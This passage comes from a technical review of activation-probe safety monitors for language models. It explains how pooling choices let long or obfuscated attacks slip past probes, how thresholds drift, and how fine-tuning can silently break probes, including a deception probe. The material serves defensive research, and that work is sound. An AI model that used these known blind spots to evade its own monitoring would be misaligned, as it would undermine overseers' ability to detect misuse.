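The mean-pooled probe missed about one in seven short attacks and nearly all long ones. Tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed the failure on long attacks.

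### Why averages miss attacks and maxima flag too much

Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score +4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if its mean score is above zero. In a 50-token prompt, the mean is (80 − 30)/50 = 1, so the probe flags it. If the user pastes the same request into 900,000 tokens of code, the mean is almost exactly −1 and the probe does not flag it. The harmful tokens score the same as before, but the many harmless tokens pull the mean below zero.

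Attention pooling helps, but it can still miss a harmful request in a long prompt. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the request gets 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 2.2% in the long one. The long prompt then scores about −0.9 and still passes. In Kramár and colleagues' results for long prompts, the attention probe missed most of the attacks and flagged none of the harmless prompts. This contradicts their explanation, given at one point, that its trouble with long prompts comes from over-triggering.

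Taking the highest token score solves the dilution problem, because the maximum is +4 however much code surrounds the request. But it also gives every harmless token a chance to set off the alarm. If a harmless token scores above zero with probability $p$, and tokens vary independently, the chance of a false alarm on a prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a 50-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.005% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but the third row of the table shows the same effect. When Kramár and colleagues replaced an attention probe's weighted average with a maximum, the probe caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

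The selected probe is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest window:

$$s = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $a_j$ its attention weight. The full version has ten such heads. With equal weights, a stray harmless token that scores +4 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.5, so the probe ignores it. The 20-token request fills at least one whole window, which scores +4 at any prompt length.

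### What the repair costs and what it leaves open

Probes trained on long prompts missed even fewer long attacks than the selected probe. But training them cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory.

Kramár and colleagues picked their preferred design after comparing test results, so its true miss rate may be slightly higher than the reported 3.0%. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions, to search about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve was not given the idea of taking a maximum over tokens but found designs that do this, and one of them performed about as well as the selected probe. However, the search used some long prompts in its feedback, so it is weaker evidence that a design can generalise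 from short prompts alone.

No design was best on every shift. One linear probe with a moving average missed 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Attacks that a language model had rewritten to hide their purpose were hard for nearly every method to detect. The selected probe missed 42.5% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

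*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a training-free guardrail that compares a prompt's activations with stored examples. It recommends reading the activations every 256 tokens and using a separate set of long examples for long prompts. The separate set improved detection without harming performance on short prompts.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) instead trained a probe on long material. The probe monitors an agent built on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. A language model split recorded agent sessions into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled more than a million of them, so the probe can learn where in a session the harm occurs. It updates a small memory at every token, so each score also reflects earlier messages.

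They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of difficult harmless sessions. Counting by session matters because a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks will interrupt 63% of harmless sessions that are 100 chunks long, if errors are independent. At the chosen threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. This is a strong result, although the team's own attack generator supplied much of the data for both training and testing. The probe also reduced the estimated success rate of recorded attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attackers had adapted those attacks to Beam without the probe in place.

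### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A probe doesn't have to make every decision alone. In a cascade, it settles the clear cases and sends the rest to a slower, more accurate classifier. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the larger model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

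With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper reports the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, but the saving is convincing at either figure. The reduction in error is less certain, because the error bars overlap and the team chose the operating point that did best on the test results.

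A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe confidently passes. If 30% of attacks score below $\tau_1$, the system will miss at least 30% however good the larger model is. If the first stage is a mean-pooled probe, most long attacks would probably never reach the larger model.

Anthropic's system, described in the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper, has produced the best evidence from real traffic. It protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe reads activations from every layer as the model writes its reply. Cunningham and colleagues also had to balance the risk of diluting signals against the risk of reacting to stray tokens. In training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger it. They also gave the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in the training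 loss, because otherwise the probe would have learned to flag the harmless opening of a harmful exchange.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month from 1 December 2025 in a "shadow" deployment, which normally means that the system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which gives almost equal weight to the probe's score and the separate classifier's. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the computation of Anthropic's earlier classifier, which read every exchange in full. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at roughly 1% of what the model itself uses.

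Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87% from its original system's 0.38%, to about 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, and the drop from that is only about a third. Two intermediate versions without a probe refused slightly less often, at 0.036% and 0.038%, so the probe's clear benefit is that the system needs less computation.

The team tested robustness by paying people to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability, and none found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is more demanding than a fixed test set because the attackers could adjust their attacks to what the system did. But 226,000 attempts on an earlier version found two serious vulnerabilities, and counts this small can't show which version is safer.

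The live test has no recall figure because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges the traffic contained. The paper also doesn't settle the problem of very long inputs, because its offline comparison of probes and classifiers cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens.

### Why another set of probes held up

Probes trained on one dataset sometimes work well on others. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic text to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or financial decisions. They found that the probes also worked well on text from other sources. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, most no longer than 200 words, and the probes read one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

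On six other collections, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with assistants, the attention probe had an average AUC of 0.916. It far outperformed a classifier based on word counts, so wording alone doesn't explain the result. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes. The exception was the mental health posts, where the probes did worse than almost all the language models in the comparison.

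These tests differ from the Gemini study in length, since no text was longer than 4,000 tokens. The property they tested for was also easier to detect by averaging over a text, because the stakes of a conversation about chest pain, for example, show up in most of its sentences. Mean pooling worked almost as well as attention. But when McKenzie and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked for a holiday itinerary and then for advice on harassing people, the harmless first half lowered the score.

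The test sets were also easier. GPT-4o labelled the examples, and the team discarded those it found ambiguous or was unsure about. Kramár and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately included harmless questions that resemble attacks.

The two studies also measured success differently, which makes the contrast between them look larger than it is. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an AUC of 0.916, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. Their best language model caught 55%. They advise against using the probe alone where false alarms affect users directly, and recommend it as a first filter.

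### A good ranking with a useless threshold

A detector can have a high AUC but low recall because AUC averages recall over every false-positive rate, including rates that no operator would accept. Suppose 5% of harmless prompts sound so alarming that they score higher than every harmful prompt, and the other 95% score lower than every harmful prompt. The AUC is 0.95, but any threshold that flags only 1% of harmless prompts is above every harmful prompt's score, so the detector catches no harmful prompts.

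To set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, an operator typically scores a sample of harmless prompts and picks the value that 5% of them exceed. That rate holds only for prompts like those in the sample, so it can change on new traffic even if the model stays the same.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether fixed thresholds hold on a new dataset, using detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set the thresholds on Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat, changing only the harmless prompts, not the model weights or the detectors. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with stored harmless and malicious examples. Its false-positive rate rose from the intended 5% to 23.6% on Llama-2, 11.6% on Llama-3, 27.2% on Mistral and 25.2% on Vicuna. A linear probe on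 Llama-2 reached 19.8%.

Resetting the thresholds on real-user prompts brought false alarms closer to the target. It also showed that the detectors mostly missed some families of jailbreak, in some cases despite a high AUC. Changing the stored examples to improve detection of one family could reduce detection of others. The average over all attacks can therefore stay much the same even when the system stops detecting one family.

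Text-based safeguards have the same weakness. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines a guardrail for agents that measures how similar texts are. The guardrail's calibrated threshold produced no alerts on 192 calibration replies from either of two models. On legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of the first model's replies and 35.9% of the second's. For the first model, the calibrated threshold had also cut detections of real failures from 11 out of 19 to one, yet it still didn't achieve the promised false-positive rate on the new tasks.

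A threshold can also be too high for new data. When Fomin tested a malicious-prompt classifier on datasets left out of its training, the best threshold was a probability of 0.01, compared with the default of 0.5. Using the lower threshold raised F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.793 to 0.848. An operator couldn't have known the best threshold in advance, because it came from the test data. McKenzie and colleagues' probes also tended to give probabilities that were too low, by an amount that varied between datasets.

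### What rare harm does to false alarms

The damage from a drifting threshold depends on how rare harmful requests are. If a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the detector has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

The table shows the effect of changing the false-positive rate while recall stays at 80%, with 100 harmful requests in a million. That is a tenth of the rate in the earlier example, where one prompt in a thousand was harmful.

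| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 2% | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| 25% | 80 | 249,975 | 0.03% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% adds 10,000 alarms per million requests but catches no more of the harmful ones. If staff can review only 10,000 alarms and pick them at random, they will find about 40 harmful requests instead of nearly all 80. A rise from 5% to 25%, roughly the increase seen with MTK on Mistral and Vicuna, would add 200,000 alarms.

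Published precision figures depend just as heavily on the assumed rate of harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by a model, assumes that 8% of cases are unethical when it reports precision. At that rate, 87% of the alarms from a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. If 100 requests in a million were harmful, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

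Cascades reduce this problem because a false alarm at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Anthropic's probe would escalate about 55,000 of every million queries, far too many to refuse, but the second stage brings refusals down to 500. If the traffic contained 100 harmful queries and the system caught 80 of them, 16% of refusals would be correct. A first-stage threshold that drifted towards flagging more queries would mainly increase the computing bill, but one that drifted the other way would let harmful queries through without a second check.

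Operators can correct some of this drift without labels. When nearly all traffic is harmless, they can set the threshold at a fixed percentile of recent scores to keep the number of alarms roughly constant. They still need labelled attacks, including long ones, to measure recall, because a mean-pooled probe can meet its false-alarm target while missing 99% of long attacks.

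## Probes after fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation

The third premise is that a probe still works after someone compresses or fine-tunes the model it monitors, or replaces that model with a distilled version.

If it doesn't, the cause may be drift or erasure. Drift means that the changed model still holds the information, but no longer along the probe's old direction, so an operator can correct the probe. Drift occurred in the four-prompt example, where a quarter turn of the activations made the old direction useless. Erasure means that the activations no longer hold the information, so no probe can read it.

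### Rounding noise in an unchanged model

Activations vary slightly even when nobody updates the model. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on how many prompts it processes together (the batch size), and different orders give different rounding errors. To measure whether this matters, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes to detect sentiment or spam from the activations of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then ran them at other batch sizes and numerical precisions.

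When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts differed between two runs. By the twentieth token of the model's reply, 2.8% differed, mostly because the text itself had changed. Rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks next, and the model then writes something different. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size gave different tokens in a quarter of replies by the twentieth token. Where the tokens had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they matched at every position Khatri checked.

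The AUC moved by at most 0.0005, and accuracy at the twentieth token moved by 0.31 percentage points. About nine times that share of verdicts changed, but nearly as many switched in one direction as in the other, so an operator who compares only accuracy will miss most of the changes. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these probes, since they have to work at low false-positive rates on harder data. Gemma-3-4B failed outright in float16, another 16-bit format, because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can store and became invalid.

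Duan, who tested real updates, counts a 0.05 fall in AUC as a big drop. That is a hundred times the largest change Khatri saw from rounding.

### Twelve updates to two models

In June 2026, Duan published what the paper calls the first systematic test of whether activation monitors survive routine updates. Duan fitted probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them again after quantising or fine-tuning the models. The four monitors were for harmful content, private personal data, refusal or compliance, and high-stakes situations. The high-stakes monitor used synthetic text. The twelve updates were five forms of quantisation and seven of fine-tuning. The study covered 2,520 cells, Duan's term for tests of one monitor at one layer after one update.

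About 2% of the quantisation cells had big drops, compared with 43% to 54% of the fine-tuning cells, depending on the type of fine-tuning. About one in seven fine-tuning cells became unusable, while none of the 840 quantisation cells did.

Duan's explanation is that quantisation methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. If quantisation changes the activation (4, 3) from the earlier example to (4.1, 2.9), the score along (3, 1) goes from 15 to 15.2. Fine-tuning can shift or rotate many activations in the same way, so the errors don't average out. The explanation fits the numbers, but Duan measured where probes fail and did not measure which internal directions moved.

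Quantisation was riskier when combined with further training. QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a model already compressed to four bits, was especially damaging, even though its four-bit format did little harm by itself. An operator who has checked a probe on the compressed model has to check it again after training an adapter.

The monitors differed even more than the updates. The share of cells with a big drop ranged from 7.9% for refusal-compliance to 57.1% for privacy. These shares appear to pool all twelve updates; if so, fine-tuning alone must have damaged the privacy probes in well over half of their cells. Duan suggests that the privacy probes are fragile because the difference they detect is small. The texts with and without personal data are otherwise matched, so the difference may lie along directions that vary little and that fine-tuning can easily displace. Two of the seven fine-tuning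 conditions also retrained the model on how to handle personal data.

That second explanation is plausible and fits the results for the harmfulness probes, which failed mainly after safety-related fine-tuning and lost only 0.017 in AUC after a privacy fine-tune. But the refusal-compliance probes usually still worked even when the fine-tuning targeted refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it.

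The 2,520 cells are much weaker evidence than 2,520 independent tests would be. The totals imply about 30 cells, from different layers and repeats, for each combination of model, monitor and update. If fine-tuning shifts the activations at one layer, it usually shifts them at the next too, because the residual stream carries the change to later layers. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells seem to come from about 14 fine-tuned versions of two models. They show convincingly that fine-tuning can break a probe, but they can't give a reliable failure rate for a third model.

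### Evidence that the information survives

To tell drift from erasure, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells and measured how much of the lost performance came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{old probe}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{before update}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{old probe}}}$$

If an update lowers a probe's AUC from 0.855 to 0.715 and a new probe reaches 0.852, the new probe has recovered 98% of the lost AUC. The median recovery in Duan's test was 98.1%, so the updated models still contained nearly all the information the probes needed.

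This is less surprising than it sounds, because a privacy probe detects whether the prompt contains personal data, and the model computes its activations from that prompt. Unless fine-tuning destroys the model's ability to understand the text, a new probe will find a feature in the activations that predicts the label, though it may not be the one the old probe used. Fine-tuning could more plausibly erase information about the model itself, such as whether it is lying, because the text may not reveal it. Duan's four monitors provide little evidence on whether this happens.

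Better evidence for drift comes from repairing the old probe without new labels. Duan runs the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, which gives pairs of activations $h$ and $h'$, and then fits a map $A$ for each layer so that

$$A h' \approx h$$

The old probe then takes $Ah'$ as input instead of $h'$. In the four-prompt example, the quarter turn moved (4, 3) to (−3, 4). The map that sends (a, b) to (b, −a) reverses the turn, so the old direction works again. Fitting this map requires no information about which prompts are harmful.

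Duan tested this realignment on 216 cells covering three fine-tuning updates. Of these, 105 had not lost enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The table breaks them down by monitor.

| Monitor | Cells repaired, out of 54 | Change in AUC before repair |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | −0.13 to −0.15 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | −0.017 after the privacy update, larger falls after safety updates |
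| High stakes | 24 | −0.013 to −0.045 |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | −0.001 to −0.010 |

A cell counted as "repaired" if realignment recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which is a low standard. The actual recoveries were much better. The privacy probes returned to 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951. Maps fitted to randomly mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

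Duan also reports that no cell needed its scores recalibrated, but the test could hardly have detected such a need. Recalibration normally keeps the scores in the same order, which leaves the AUC unchanged. A realigned probe could therefore have an excellent AUC and still flag far too many prompts at its old threshold.

Realignment also requires access to the original model, at least long enough to collect the pairs. An operator who still has that model could instead keep running it with its original probe as a separate guard on incoming prompts. This adds a model pass per prompt but avoids drift, at least for properties of the prompt.

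A map that matches the activations more closely does not necessarily make the probe work better. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found this when mapping probes between separately trained models. Most of what a map has to match is irrelevant to any one probe, so a map can have a small average error but a large error along the direction the probe uses. The operator still has to test the repaired probe on labelled examples.

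### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also proposes first checking the probes that seem most likely to fail. A statistical model predicts each cell's change in AUC from facts available before the update, such as the monitor, layer, type of update, the probe's original performance and the distance between the two classes of activations. Duan compared the model with simple lookup rules, which predict the average AUC loss seen earlier for the same kind of update, layer or monitor.

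The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means a perfect ordering. For each row, Duan trained the predictor without the named item, then tested it on that item.

| Left out of training | Best lookup rule | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One monitor | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

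The predictions are accurate enough to help operators decide which cells to recheck first. An operator who could recheck only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops by using the learned predictor to choose them than by using the alternatives. Most of the predictor's accuracy comes from basic facts about the monitor, the model, the layer and the update, which alone gave a correlation of 0.669. Adding all the measurements of the probes and activations raised it to 0.703.

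The gain was smallest for a new model, where the predictor improved on the best lookup rule by only 0.03. The study had only two models, so this test trained on one and predicted the other. Training such a predictor also requires a record of measured failures, which most operators don't have. They can still use the main pattern and, after any fine-tuning, start by rechecking narrow probes, such as those for personal data. Duan says explicitly that prediction can't replace measuring the probes again.

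### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos reached a more encouraging result in October 2026. The study fitted probes to four base models, trained to predict text but not to chat, and applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples selected with DeepSeek's larger model R1.

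Tsatsos also compared these XSTest probes with text classifiers. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups of prompts and tested each probe on the group left out of its training.

On XSTest, the probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On harder prompts from OR-Bench, which the probes had not been trained on, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The XSTest figures come from only eight test groups, so the true losses could be somewhat larger. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the interval extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the training sets for the eight tests largely overlap. But the measured losses were small in four model families and on both datasets, which is good evidence that these probes still work on the modified models.

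The probes still worked even though the activations had shifted considerably. Tsatsos compared the safety direction of each successor (the difference between its mean activations on unsafe and safe prompts) with that of its base model. Instruction tuning rotated the direction by 17 to 34 degrees, and distillation rotated it by 31 to 35 degrees. Under distillation, directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so distillation evidently shifted the activations in general rather than the representation of harm in particular.

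A preliminary run included models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, where the model learns from rewards instead of example answers. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models', and the AUC changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos dropped these models from the study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works on a changed model.

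Although the AUC stayed stable, the probes raised more false alarms after distillation. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming requests on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Many scores rose while the order of the prompts stayed much the same, so an operator who checked only the AUC would have missed this large increase.

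A threshold tuned on one dataset can fail on another even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and applied it to OR-Bench, still on the base models. It caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which score lower than the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The untuned default threshold did better, catching 59% to 81%.

### How much a rotation should cost

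A simple model predicts how much AUC a probe should lose when the safety direction rotates. Suppose safe and unsafe activations form two clouds, each with spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and their centres are a distance $D$ apart. If a probe scores activations by their position along the line between the centres, the two classes' average scores differ by $D$.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the score of a random unsafe prompt minus that of a random safe one has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

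$$\text{AUC}_{\text{old}} = \Phi\left(\frac{D}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

Now suppose that an update rotates the line between the centres by an angle $\theta$ and the probe stays where it was. Only the part of the gap that lies along the probe still counts, and that part has length $D\cos\theta$. The spread is the same in every direction, so it doesn't change. Replacing $D$ with $D\cos\theta$, and using $\Phi^{-1}$ to undo $\Phi$ in the old formula, gives

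$$\text{AUC}_{\text{new}} = \Phi\left(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_{\text{old}})\right)$$

If the old AUC is 0.90, $\Phi^{-1}(0.90)$ is 1.28. At 30 degrees, the cosine is 0.87, the product is 1.11 and the new AUC is about 0.87. At 60 degrees, the product is 0.64 and the AUC falls to 0.74. At 90 degrees, the cosine is zero and the AUC is 0.5, which matches the quarter turn in the four-prompt example. The AUC falls slowly at first because the cosine stays close to 1 for small angles.

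The table compares this prediction with Tsatsos's measurements on XSTest.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC on base | Predicted AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.861 | 0.897 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
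| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.862 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.888 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.899 | 0.942 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.938 |

The probes did better than predicted in all eight cases, partly because the successors separated the classes slightly more clearly than the base models did. On the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe reached 0.930, compared with 0.908 on the base. Starting from 0.930, the formula predicts 0.886 for the old probe, much closer to the measured 0.897.

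The rest may come from movement that doesn't affect the probe's scores. Suppose the activations in the four-prompt example have a third coordinate, which is 0 for every prompt. An update then raises it to 2 for the harmful prompts and changes nothing else. The difference of means goes from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 2), a rotation of 32 degrees. But the old probe gives the third coordinate no weight, so every prompt gets the same score as before and the AUC doesn't change.

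To test this explanation, Tsatsos calculated what share of the separation available in each successor the old probe still captured. In the distilled models, the probe captured 88% to 98%, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the rotation alone. In the chat models, it captured more than expected in some families and less in others. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory, which is right for a comparison of four families.

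The formula is still useful as a warning against judging a probe by how far it has rotated. At these levels of AUC, even the pessimistic calculation gives a loss of only about 0.05 for a rotation of 35 degrees. In the measurements, the size of the rotation had no clear relation to the change in AUC, so it is safer to test the probe directly.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Duan found large drops in about half of the fine-tuning cells, while Tsatsos found almost no loss after much heavier training. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies overlap on only one kind of data. Both studies used XSTest, which Duan used to build the refusal-compliance monitor, the most stable of the four. In the repair test, that monitor's AUC typically changed by between −0.001 and −0.010, which is consistent with Tsatsos's results. Tsatsos didn't test anything like the privacy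 probes, which failed most often.

XSTest probes are not always safe to reuse after a model is fine-tuned. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fitted ordinary probes to XSTest on two Qwen2.5 models and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples about refusals. The probes' AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7-billion-parameter one. Probes that describe each prompt by its distance from a set of reference examples lost less. Quantisation alone reduced AUC by at most 0.04 on the smaller model and by almost nothing on the larger one.

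A few hundred examples damaged the probes more in that study than 800,000 did in Tsatsos's, so the amount of training is evidently a poor guide to whether a probe will still work. The content of the training might matter more, since refusal examples concern the distinction that these probes detect. But developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Tsatsos's probes worked on four such models.

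Another possible explanation is the token position at which the probes were applied. Duan's probes read the final token. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the plain prompt, without the chat template that normally surrounds it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on six base models to tell AI-written German texts from human ones, then applied them to the models' post-trained versions. The probes lost little performance at the tokens of the text itself but much more at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, especially in the upper layers.

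Laubrock reports the losses in $d'$, the measure of class separation used earlier for steering vectors ($D/\sigma$ in the notation above). The average loss at the text tokens was at most 0.15, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 to 0.88. The average loss at the last position, in the upper third of the network, was between 0.7 and 1.9, and even a loss of 0.7 would lower the same AUC to 0.78.

Many of the text-token probes scored so close to perfect that a small loss wouldn't show, which makes the comparison less reliable than it seems. But on short chat messages, where the probes had room to get worse, the largest loss at the text tokens was only 0.16. The pattern was similar in one of Duan's smaller tests, where probes on the model's response lost an average of 0.08 in AUC across 12 cells, compared with 0.03 for probes on the prompt. Fine-tuning seems to disturb the positions where a model prepares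 and writes its answer more than those where it reads the question.

If this explanation is right, Tsatsos's results somewhat overstate how well probes hold up in deployed chat models. Those models receive users' messages inside a chat template, and many probes read one of the template's closing tokens. The explanation remains a guess because nobody has yet varied the reading position, the fine-tuning data and the monitored property separately.

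Laubrock's results also qualify the claim that fine-tuning causes only drift. New probes trained on the post-trained models could still detect authorship at the last position, but in four of the six model families they did worse than base-model probes on at least one collection of texts. The largest drop in $d'$ was 0.90, for Gemma-3-4B on textbook summaries. Some of the information had disappeared from that position, although it was still present at the tokens of the text. An operator whose probe fails in this way could try probing a different position before giving up.

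### When features change their role

Rotation and realignment treat fine-tuning as a change of coordinates, but fine-tuning can also change which prompts activate a given feature. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Feature Drift* using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few active features. They trained the autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions.

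The old features still described the new activations fairly well, with an error about 7 to 8 percentage points higher than on the base models and ordinary text. Most of that increase came from switching to chat data rather than from changing the model. But the chat models used the features differently. At the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two versions' activations clearly diverged, the versions shared only a tenth to a half of their active features. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that substantial fine-tuning disrupts individual features but leaves raw activations highly aligned.

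Refusal is an example of why this could matter for a monitor. Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones in the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, and the two lists shared only five features. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe replies to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's list left it at about 70%.

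A probe fitted to the base model could therefore keep recognising harmful prompts but be of little use for predicting how the chat model will respond to them. This is consistent with Tsatsos's results, which concern whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. A stable AUC on harmful prompts does not show that the probe can predict refusals.

Fitting a new probe to the updated model isn't enough either, because the same recipe can produce a probe that generalises differently. Laubrock trained probes on simple statements about which country a city is in, then tested them on negated versions. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes mostly ranked false negated statements above true ones, with AUCs equivalent to about 0.18 and 0.16. They had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, probes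 from the same recipe reached about 0.69 and 0.98. The update helped in this case, but a test on simple statements alone would not have shown the change.

Training a model against a probe, for example by penalising it whenever the probe fires, can change what the probe reads. Ordinary training may sometimes do the same. *The Probe Went Silent* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, describes a case from the *Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper by FAR.AI. According to the post, a deception probe's AUC on material from outside the training task fell from 0.991 to 0.376 after reinforcement learning on a coding task, with no penalty linked to the probe. This is one result, reported second-hand, but it contrasts sharply with Tsatsos's preliminary run, in which the reinforcement-learning models had hardly changed. An AUC so far below 0.5 also looks more like drift than erasure, because the probe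 would score about 0.5 if the signal had been erased.

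## Steering after further training

For steering, the third premise means that the edit still changes behaviour as intended after further training. Fine-tuning can weaken the edit because it changes the layers that respond to it.

### Steering at run time and steering in the weights

Run-time steering uses extra code to edit the activations each time the model processes a prompt. The steering vector stays outside the model, so fine-tuning can't alter it, although the fine-tuned model may respond to it differently. An operator can instead build the edit into the weights so that the model needs no extra code, which suits developers who publish models for others to download and run.

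The scaling edit described earlier can move into the weights because it is linear. A layer adds an output $Wz$ to the residual stream, where $z$ is a vector inside the layer and $W$ is the layer's output matrix. To strengthen the part of that output along a direction $d$ of length one, the operator changes the matrix once:

$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

If $d$ is (1, 0), this multiplies the first row of $W$ by $1 + a$. With $a$ = 0.5, a layer that used to output (2, 5) now outputs (3, 5). Changing $W$ in this way can't reproduce the effect of adding a fixed vector, because the added vector doesn't depend on $z$.

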